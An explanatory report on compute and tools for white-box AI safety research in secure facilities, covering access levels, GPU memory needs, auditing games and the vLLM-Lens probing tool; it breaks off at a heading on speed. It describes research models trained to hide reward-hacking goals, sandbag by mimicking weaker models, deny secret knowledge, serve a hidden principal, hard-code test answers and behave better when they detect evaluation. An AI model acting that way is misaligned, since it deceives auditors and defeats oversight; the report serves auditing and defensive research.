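# Compute and tools for white-box AI safety research inside secure facilities

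## What white-box research is and what determines its hardware needs

White-box research studies an AI model by reading or changing its internal computation. Most outside researchers cannot do this with the leading proprietary models. They have black-box access, which means they can only send in text and read the output. A few get grey-box access, which adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. One reason developers withhold fuller access is that a model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. One proposal is to leave the file where it is and bring researchers to it in a secure facility, a guarded site perhaps with no internet connection. The size of the facility and the equipment it needs depend on what the researchers do there.

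### What researchers read and change

Today's large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector, one per token, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into scores, called logits, for each possible next token, and a sampling procedure uses them to pick one.

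The weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers inside the layers, and they stay the same for every input. Researchers can look at them directly but learn little from reading a trillion numbers. The weights matter mostly because the model can't run without them and because changing them changes the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for one input, including the residual stream. They disappear after the run unless somebody saves them. Researchers record activations to find out what information is present at a given layer, or overwrite them during a run to see how this affects the answer.

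To train a model, someone chooses a loss function, which measures how far the output is from what it should be. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and training uses it to update the weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, note that a researcher may want to see gradients without applying the update, for example to find the parts of a model that contribute most to an answer. The training data is the text the model learned from. It is not part of the model, and researchers search it to check whether the model could have been trained on a dangerous fact or a test question.

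Four kinds of work use these materials. Interpretability research tries to explain how and why a model behaves as it does. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property such as deception from the model's activations. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run to shift the model's behaviour and test whether the vector represents what the researcher thinks it does. A fine-tuning attack trains the model further to strip its safeguards or bring out hidden capabilities, so testers can learn the worst that a thief or a determined user could get from it. Training-data analysis searches the corpus for the source of a behaviour. Training-data attribution, a more ambitious form of this analysis, estimates which examples contributed to the behaviour.

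In 2023, Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers about the access that each field needs. Interpretability was one of the most demanding areas, since it often requires both inspecting and modifying a model's internals. Evaluations of what models can do mostly needed only sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning, although the researchers thought it important to move beyond purely behavioural tests. Some interviewees had dropped whole lines of work because they lacked a suitable model. Blind audits of models with planted flaws have since given more direct evidence of how useful internal access is.

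### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed scheme for outside evaluators' access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They wrote it because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. The scheme has three levels of access, and each includes everything in the level below.

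| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, also to earlier training checkpoints and to a version without harmlessness training; raw reasoning traces; safety filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data; system prompt; safety measures and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities of output tokens, and responses of the safety filters | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and the methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days |
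| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and full access to the safety filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, and safety datasets | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Actual practice falls short of AL1 in at least one respect, since outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. At the other end of the scale, they report that nobody outside a developer had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, based on public information as of January 2026.

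The four kinds of work do not correspond exactly to the levels. A basic fine-tuning attack is possible at AL2, because a developer can accept a dataset, train on it and return a model to query without revealing the weights. Probes and steering require AL3 (the paper's general scheme counts some views of activations as grey-box, but its AL2 list leaves them out). Training-data analysis fits the levels worst, because attribution needs the training examples themselves and AL3 provides only a breakdown of what the datasets contain.

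The AL3 list also does not include a copy of the weight file. An evaluator could in principle do everything on the list using a machine they do not control. Any secure arrangement has to rely on this difference between using the weights and holding them.

### Three ways to protect the model

Securing the weight file is not enough, however. Charnock and colleagues cite work that recovered details of a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities, and they warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct embedding layers or even weights. So the developer also has to control egress, which is anything that leaves the secure environment: results, logs, notes and saved activations. There are three broad ways to do this, and they differ mainly in whom each side has to trust.

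The first is an air-gapped facility. The machines that hold the model have no outside network connection, researchers come to them in person, and somebody inspects what they bring in and take out. The method is old and easy to understand, and it allows open-ended work because researchers can look at one result and decide what to try next. But it is inconvenient, because every software package, dataset and helper model has to be inside before the work starts or pass through inspection later. Both sides must also trust whoever runs the site.

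A hardware enclave is a processor mode that encrypts data in use and hides it from the machine's operator. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. In principle, the developer can then keep the weights from the evaluator while the evaluator keeps the test questions from the developer. Both parties must trust the chip maker and the code they have both approved, so enclaves suit a fixed test better than exploration. Charnock and colleagues doubt that such privacy-preserving tools are ready for reliable use at scale, and say the tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate. They add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, which is awkward for a site that is supposed to be offline.

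The third option is to work inside the developer's own systems, either on the premises or through a special interface that returns activations while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. The hardware and tools are already there, and no copy of the model has to leave. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest a version of this for the most sensitive material, which part of an audit team would see on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. (Their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade the confidence an audit deserves and are a different scale from AL1 to AL3.) This option makes the research less independent, because the developer controls the machine, can usually watch the work, and has to spare staff to support it.

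Nothing stops a developer from combining these. An air-gapped room could contain servers with enclaves, and some developers might insist on both.

### How much memory the weights take

Whichever protection the parties choose, the model has to run, and for that its weights must sit in the fast memory attached to the GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. The basic sum is short:

weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

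At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a common precision for training and research, a model of one trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes (TB). Rounding the parameters to 8 bits reduces that to 1 TB, and rounding them to 4 bits reduces it to 0.5 TB. Real file sizes are close to this calculation but don't match it exactly. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at 56.9 GiB in 16 bits and 29.0 GiB in 8 bits (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte), where the calculation gives 55.9 and 27.9 GiB. Another Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, shrinks only from 51.8 to 28.8 GiB, probably because 8-bit files tend to leave some layers at 16 bits.

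An NVIDIA H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, and a node (one server with several GPUs) commonly holds eight of them, for a total of about 1.1 TB. A trillion-parameter model therefore just fits on one node at 8 bits and needs two nodes at 16 bits.

Weights that just fit in memory leave little room for the other data a model needs. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The space available for this cache limits how many long conversations can run at once. A sample log in *Parallelism and Scaling*, from the documentation of vLLM, a widely used inference server (software that runs a large model efficiently across many GPUs), shows room for 643,232 tokens, enough for about 15.7 simultaneous requests of 40,960 tokens each. Training needs much more memory, because it has to hold gradients and other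 running values for the weights it updates.

Developers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish parameter counts. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a comparison table that lists total sizes of 375 to 975 billion parameters for five open-weight models, whose weights are published, but gives no size for three closed models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Facility planners therefore have to base their estimates on open-weight models and add a margin for uncertainty.

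Three such models show the range of sizes. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters, according to *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to its developer's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to its Hugging Face model card (*Kimi K3*). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) identifies it as the largest open-weight release as of July 2026. The formula gives the following, counting only weights and rounding up to whole H200 nodes:

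| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 trillion | 0.5 TB, 1 node | 1.0 TB, 1 node | 2.0 TB, 2 nodes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 TB, 1 node | 1.6 TB, 2 nodes | 3.2 TB, 3 nodes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB, 2 nodes | 2.8 TB, 3 nodes | 5.6 TB, 5 nodes |

Hardware needs depend on the precision of a model's weights as much as on its size. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's weights at 4 bits and trained the model to tolerate this, so the version people use takes roughly 0.9 TB, including the parts kept at higher precision, and fits on a single node. A researcher who wants gradients will often need a 16-bit copy, which fills three nodes.

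### Why the idle parameters still need room

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, like the two Kimi models. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has one large feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this with many smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each token to a few of them. Each of V4-Pro's 61 layers has 384 such experts and activates 6 of them per token, along with one shared expert that every token uses.

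All the experts stay loaded in memory because the ones in use change from token to token and from layer to layer. In most layers, the gate chooses experts using activations that are not computed until the run reaches that layer. A server that handles many requests together will soon need nearly all the experts, and fetching them from disk on demand is possible in principle but very slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an early and much smaller model of this type, which needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model and the computation of a 13-billion-parameter one.

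Nearly all of V4-Pro's parameters are in its experts, and each token uses only one expert in 64. The model's published dimensions include a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide and an inner width of 3,072 for each expert. Assuming the usual three weight matrices per expert, each expert has about 66 million parameters, and 384 experts in each of 61 layers come to about 1.55 trillion. The total parameter count determines how many GPUs a facility needs, while the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. A handful of researchers may well need every GPU just to hold the model, even if they leave most of the arithmetic capacity idle.

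White-box work also needs storage for the activations researchers save. Saving V4-Pro's activations at each layer, as one vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers per token, takes about 0.87 MB per token. A modest sample of a million tokens therefore fills 0.87 TB, as much as the model itself. V4-Pro's residual stream is four times as wide as the vector each layer takes in, so saving all of it for the same sample would take 3.5 TB. Kimi K3 departs from the standard design in a different way, with layers that also read the residual streams of earlier layers. Tools that assume a single, standard residual stream will need to be adapted for both models.

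Training data is larger still. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which take up about 130 TB at four bytes per token. Ordinary disks can hold this data, and searching it doesn't require a GPU.

### Dividing a model between GPUs

No single H200 can hold any of these models, so the inference server has to split them across GPUs. vLLM offers two main ways to do this. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the GPUs in a node. Each GPU holds a slice of the layer's matrices, computes its part, and combines the result with the others before the next step. Pipeline parallelism gives each node a group of consecutive layers. The first node runs its layers and passes the activations to the next node, which runs the layers that follow.

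Tensor parallelism needs faster links between GPUs than pipeline parallelism does, because the GPUs must exchange results within every layer, for every token. NVIDIA's NVLink connection between H200s carries 900 GB per second, compared with 128 GB per second for the standard PCIe bus. Pipeline parallelism transfers activations only between one run of layers and the next. The vLLM documentation therefore usually recommends tensor parallelism across the GPUs inside a node and pipeline parallelism between nodes. For V4-Pro at 8 bits on two nodes of eight GPUs, each node would hold about thirty layers, and each GPU would hold an eighth of every matrix in those layers. This would take up around 100 GB on each GPU and leave about 40 GB free. Mixture-of-experts models can also be split using expert parallelism, which places whole experts on different GPUs.

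Someone who only wants a model's answers doesn't see any of this, but a white-box researcher has to deal with it. In the two-node arrangement, the activations of layer 20 are on one machine and those of layer 50 are on another. Under the standard form of tensor parallelism, every GPU in a node has the complete residual stream after each layer, but the intermediate values inside the layer are split across the GPUs. A tool that records or changes activations has to locate the pieces and combine them, but most interpretability software was first built for models small enough to fit on one GPU.

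A facility with more than one node also has to secure the network between its nodes, even though it has cut its connection to the outside. According to the vLLM project, its traffic between nodes is unencrypted, and an adversary who reached that network could run arbitrary code on the machines.

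## When outputs are not enough: blind audits of models with planted flaws

A secure facility is worth its cost only if some safety questions can't be answered by studying a model's outputs alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the first full case that such questions exist. They argue that black-box testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because an auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because the reasons it gives often don't match the computation behind its answer.

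One of their examples is sycophancy, or pandering to a user's views. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. With black-box access, the auditor can collect conversations in which the model treats them alike, but it might treat them differently in the next one. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them. This is better evidence than a set of transcripts, although the classifier may have been too weak.

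According to Casper and colleagues, each kind of access allows different work:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, including strings of gibberish that no person would think to try |
| Weights and activations | Check whether the model represents a given concept; alter activations to expose failures that are hard to trigger from the input; trace a failure to one component |
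| Permission to fine-tune | Look for capabilities that safety training suppressed but didn't remove |
| Code, documentation and training settings | Reuse the developer's tested set-up instead of spending weeks rebuilding it; spot shortcuts the developer took |
| Training data | Find harmful, biased or poisoned material and trace a flaw back to it |
| Results of internal tests | Aim new tests at what the developer didn't cover; see how the developer responded to bad results |

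None of this requires a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues propose hosting auditors in a secure research environment on the developer's premises. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites.

Their case is incomplete, though. White-box attacks dominate in research on image models, where a gradient can adjust every pixel smoothly. Text consists of separate tokens, which makes gradient attacks harder, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models were prompts written by hand. More importantly, a list of techniques doesn't show whether an auditor who has them reaches a better verdict, which can only be tested if somebody knows the right answer in advance.

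### A hidden goal

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and another team has to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers can then score the auditors and compare their tools.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective based on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

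A person who has learned the answer can't play again, so Anthropic repeated the game in 2025 with AI agents as the auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The key tools were interpretability and semantic search, which looks through training data by meaning instead of exact wording. In one published example, an agent's interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this.

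This is the best evidence so far that auditors benefit from seeing the training data as well as the model's internals. But it comes from one model, and Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so a human team may need different tools.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test. It worries evaluators because developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could catch it. The project involved the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

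The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three honest ones. Each sandbagging model performed at full strength only when its input contained a "password", which let the organisers prove that it had the capability. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors then estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging, first without permission to train the models and later with it.

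| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

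The auditors spent the first 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying out prompts and applying probes. They classified one of the five models correctly and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. (Taylor and colleagues think the auditors exaggerated their estimates, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.) They misjudged Cedar because the red team had trained it to match the output probabilities of a much weaker model, so its mistakes looked like a weak model's honest mistakes.

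The probes did point to Cedar. The auditors had trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one, and Cedar scored high on many of the tests. But the auditors didn't trust this result enough to act on it, because double negatives also set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and nobody had a good way to subtract that effect. The organisers could confirm only after the game, using the password, that Cedar's probe scores fell when it stopped sandbagging. The probes had therefore given the auditors a correct signal that the transcripts lacked, along with false alarms they couldn't rule out.

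For the next 80 person-hours, the auditors could also fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, to one task it had struggled with, and then reran the whole test. Cedar's scores jumped, especially on the tests where it had been hiding more of its ability. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on tasks that involve tools, so they missed Oak. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points.

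Even so, the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly. One reason is that a correct example can also improve an honest model's performance. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on a science test, so the auditors kept suspecting it. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal. An evaluator who only wants to measure a model's best performance doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging before.

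The method works only if the example comes from the right kind of task. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking scores. For open-ended work such as research, writing a good example answer may be impossible. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had exposed hidden capabilities in earlier studies, didn't improve any model's scores in this game.

After the game, the organisers also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. Features related to errors and hedging were active in both sandbagging models. But the most active feature in the unaltered Llama model during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this feature for a sign of sandbagging.

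Black-box methods had done much better in a trial game with simpler models, where the auditors used transcripts to catch one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the honest ones. The red team had trained both sandbagging models on the outputs of a model told to underperform, and the results sometimes contained obviously deliberate errors. How much access an auditor needs seems to depend partly on how much effort went into hiding the flaw.

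### When black-box tools did better

The largest comparison of auditing tools favours black-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or giving glowing feedback only to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a more or a less thorough method. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

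The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them examines the model's internals. One is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The most successful has the model continue raw text with no chat format. All three tools also use a helper model to write many varied prompts, and they were no better than chat without it.

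The white-box tools included SAEs, steering vectors, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations). They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty was harmful overall and cut success to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to things they didn't do, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

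Results varied widely between behaviours. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 when prefilling with a helper model. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had that model write user messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent identified the bias from these messages, and so learned about the training data without seeing any of it.

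Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model answered questions as though the user were a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs consistently helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but prefilling the model's response and having the model write the user's turn worked better.

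Cywiński and colleagues count a method as black-box if it only puts tokens in and takes tokens out. This includes options outside standard access, such as having the model complete a half-written user turn, so these results don't mean that a public chat window is enough. A developer could offer these options remotely without exposing weights or activations. For several kinds of hidden behaviour, that would be a cheaper first step than a secure facility.

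There is a fairly simple explanation for why black-box methods do so well. If a model will reveal its secret when somebody asks in the right way, a reading of its activations has little to add. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, express this as a bound:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc\* is the best accuracy an auditor could achieve in predicting the model's decision Y on a new input X. D is the set of questions and answers the auditor has already seen, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the output of a white-box tool. The term I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond D, V and X. If the model has explained its rule honestly and in full, this term is close to zero, so any white-box tool can add almost nothing.

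Zhong and colleagues tested this on 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A rule might be to violate a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above a threshold. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false one. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, methods based on gradients improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. They suggest that gradients track which facts change the decision, while the other tools mostly reflect which facts appear in the input.

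A gain of 3 to 5 points is small, but it appears with models that don't describe themselves honestly, which is where auditors most need help. Black-box tools can also fail badly on these models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports on models trained to serve the interests of one particular principal. The auditing techniques missed this loyalty unless the auditor already knew who the principal was, and even then detection rose only modestly. An automated auditor never triggered the behaviour, even in long conversations with the models.

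The white-box tools may also have fallen short partly because of the agent using them. One model in Sheshadri and colleagues' set cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers to tests. The SAE tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the truth, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. These success rates are for one fairly small AI agent using the tool, and a patient expert with more time could well do better.

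### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All of these experiments share a weakness, because a planted flaw could be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Cywiński and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data.

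Planting can also make a flaw harder to find. The sandbagging models were trained directly on when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that came to sandbag on its own might have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could catch it. But it might also resist fine-tuning in a way that a password-locked model doesn't.

The result of an audit depends partly on how the researchers planted the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), one activation-reading tool revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). It revealed more about a planted racial bias in models that were more accurate on the task they had been trained for (0.49).

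*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by studying odd behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers collected these from ordinary transcripts and edited the prompts to see which changes made each behaviour more or less common. In one case, a model made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names. The researchers then asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could use an activation oracle, an SAE or a similar tool. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier games with fine-tuned models. None of them made the predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone.

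This suggests that tests on planted flaws have made at least some white-box tools look more effective than they are. Karvonen and colleagues are cautious about generalising from their result, because most of the behaviours were simple and anyone able to query the model could have checked the answer by running the edited prompt. Anthropic mainly uses these tools where no such check exists, for instance to judge whether a model knew it was concealing something. For those uses, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating any claim about what caused a behaviour as suggestive unless an experiment confirms it. The experiment might involve changing the model's activations, which requires more access than reading them.

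### Reading, training and seeing the data

These experiments support some parts of white-box access more than others, and the clearest support is for permission to train the model. Training on one correct example brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models, and the auditors didn't have to look at any activations. This needs only AL2, the middle level of Charnock and colleagues' scheme, although fine-tuning takes more compute than running the model.

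There is less evidence that seeing the training data helps auditors, and it comes mainly from the hidden-objective game. Auditors also need the developer to agree to bring the data into the facility along with the model.

Reading internals has the most mixed record. Probes identified a sandbagging model that every other method available at the time had missed, and gradients helped with models that misdescribed themselves, but black-box tools did better in most of the direct comparisons. These results are a reason to improve white-box tools, which requires access to internals, but not yet a reason to expect that such access will make an audit succeed. We also can't tell from these experiments how well the tools would work at frontier scale, because the sandbagging models and the main AuditBench models came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. That model takes 140 GB at 16 bits, about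 an eighth of the memory in one H200 node.

For each of the following questions, the middle column gives the least access that has worked in these studies.

| Safety question | Least access shown to answer it | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a bad habit that shows up in ordinary use, such as flattery? | Ordinary chat | The agents of Sheshadri and colleagues found such habits reliably |
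| Does it treat certain users differently? | Black-box, with control over the prompt format | 14 or 15 of 16 runs for one such behaviour, on models with the weaker training against confession |
| Does it know something that it denies knowing? | Black-box, with control over the prompt format | The best methods in all three settings tested by Cywiński and colleagues |
| What drives a decision that it won't explain honestly? | Gradients | Predictions 3 to 5 points more accurate in the small models of Zhong and colleagues |
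| What can it do when it isn't holding back? | Fine-tuning on a correct example of the same task | Full performance from both sandbagging models of Taylor and colleagues |
| Is it holding back on purpose? | None reliably; fine-tuning came closest | Two of five models classified correctly |
| Has it learned a hidden goal? | Interpretability tools and a search of the training data | 42% of attempts by pooled agents at Anthropic |
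| Does it secretly serve one particular principal? | None shown | Black-box methods mostly failed, even when the auditor knew the principal |
| Does its training data contain harmful or illegal material? | The data itself | Casper and colleagues cite audits that found child-abuse material in widely used datasets |
| Is it free of a particular flaw? | None shown | The sandbagging auditors cleared only one of three honest models, even with fine-tuning |

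## Probing and steering trillion-parameter models: the UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens

The main auditing experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model, and most software for reading and changing activations works poorly on much larger models. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens, a free tool for probing and steering models with up to about a trillion parameters.

### How to train and run a probe

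To train a probe for dishonesty, researchers first collect texts they can label, such as answers a model gives while playing an honest or a dishonest character. They run the model on each text and save the residual stream at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the answer. Then they fit a classifier, often a logistic regression, to separate the two groups:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the saved vector, w is a list of learned numbers of the same length, b is a single learned number, and σ converts the result into a probability. A layer's input in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 7,168 numbers wide, so the probe has 7,169 learned numbers, which an ordinary computer can fit quickly. Running the probe on new text adds one short calculation per token, so nearly all the compute goes into running the model.

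Labelled texts that differ only in the property of interest are hard to find. If the texts also differ in tone or grammar, the probe may learn that difference instead, as the dishonesty probes did when they responded to double negatives. Researchers therefore test a probe on texts unlike its training texts. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. These probes correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that models already represent these evaluations as artificial.

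### How to compute and apply a steering vector

Steering writes to the activations instead of reading them. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, give a typical recipe. They run the model under two contrasting conditions, save the activations y⁺ and y⁻ at the same layer, and scale the difference to a length of one:

v = (y⁺ − y⁻) / ‖y⁺ − y⁻‖

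In later runs, they add a multiple of v to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. If α is too large, the model's writing degrades.

Evaluators want this method because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model act during an evaluation as if it were deployed. Anthropic has tried the same idea on a Claude model. According to the model's system card (the safety report published with it), quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one vector for evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour,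 and Claude less often mentioned that it was being tested. Random control vectors had much smaller effects.

Nobody knows in advance which layer and strength will work, so a steering study involves many runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covered 310 combinations of model and layer, with 1,000 prompts, but scored the answers for only 113 of the combinations. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters.

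### Why ordinary research libraries fail on very large models

Libraries such as TransformerLens and Hugging Face Transformers let researchers attach hooks, small functions that run when the model reaches a chosen layer and copy or change the values there. When a model is split across GPUs, researchers must also write code to find the right values.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, even though much better open-weight models were already available. It attributes this to the difficulty of the engineering as well as the cost of GPUs.

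Hugging Face Transformers is also roughly ten times slower than vLLM and uses memory less efficiently, according to the institute's developers. Researchers used to generate a model's answers in vLLM and then load the model again in Transformers to study its activations.

Attaching hooks directly to vLLM is difficult because an inference server gets its speed partly by merging operations and skipping intermediate results. For example, vLLM stores the residual stream as two separate parts, so the steering code in *VERS* (2026) has to edit their sum. In a mixture-of-experts layer, it also has to wait until the server has combined the experts' outputs. vLLM can also record a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it for each token, but ordinary hooks don't run during the replay. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026)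 explains that a hook can also change the result slightly, because it forces the GPU to write out a value that the compiler would otherwise have kept in higher precision. In tests on a very small model, though, most hook positions left the output bit-for-bit identical.

### How vLLM-Lens handles a request

vLLM-Lens is a plug-in for vLLM, developed by Alan Cooney. Its documentation, *vLLM-lens*, describes how it works. A researcher sends a prompt as usual and attaches an extra instruction, which either lists the layers whose residual stream to return or supplies a steering vector. For steering, the researcher also chooses the layers, the strength, the token positions, and whether to match the vector's size to that of the activations. The plug-in intercepts the request, installs its hooks if they aren't there yet, and sends any steering vector to the vLLM processes, typically one per GPU.

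vLLM saves time by processing tokens from many requests together, so vLLM-Lens must also work out which tokens belong to which request. Suppose one pass contains a new 200-token prompt from one researcher and one token from each of the answers being generated for two others. vLLM lines up all 202 tokens and records where each request starts and whose it is. If only the second researcher asked for steering, vLLM-Lens uses this record to add the vector to just the 201st token. One researcher can therefore run probes while another steers the same copy of the model.

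The plug-in then reads or changes the residual stream. Tensor parallelism leaves every GPU in the group with the full residual stream, so the plug-in copies it from only one of them. But it must apply steering on all of them, because each GPU continues the computation from its own copy. The plug-in moves saved activations to the server's main memory and compresses them losslessly.

Finally, the plug-in collects the activations, trims a few surplus ones because vLLM often runs slightly past the end of an answer, and returns the rest with the model's answer. The probe runs in the researcher's own code, so the model's server sends raw activations to whatever machine the researcher is using. In a secure facility, that machine also has to be inside the protected area.

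### How fast it is

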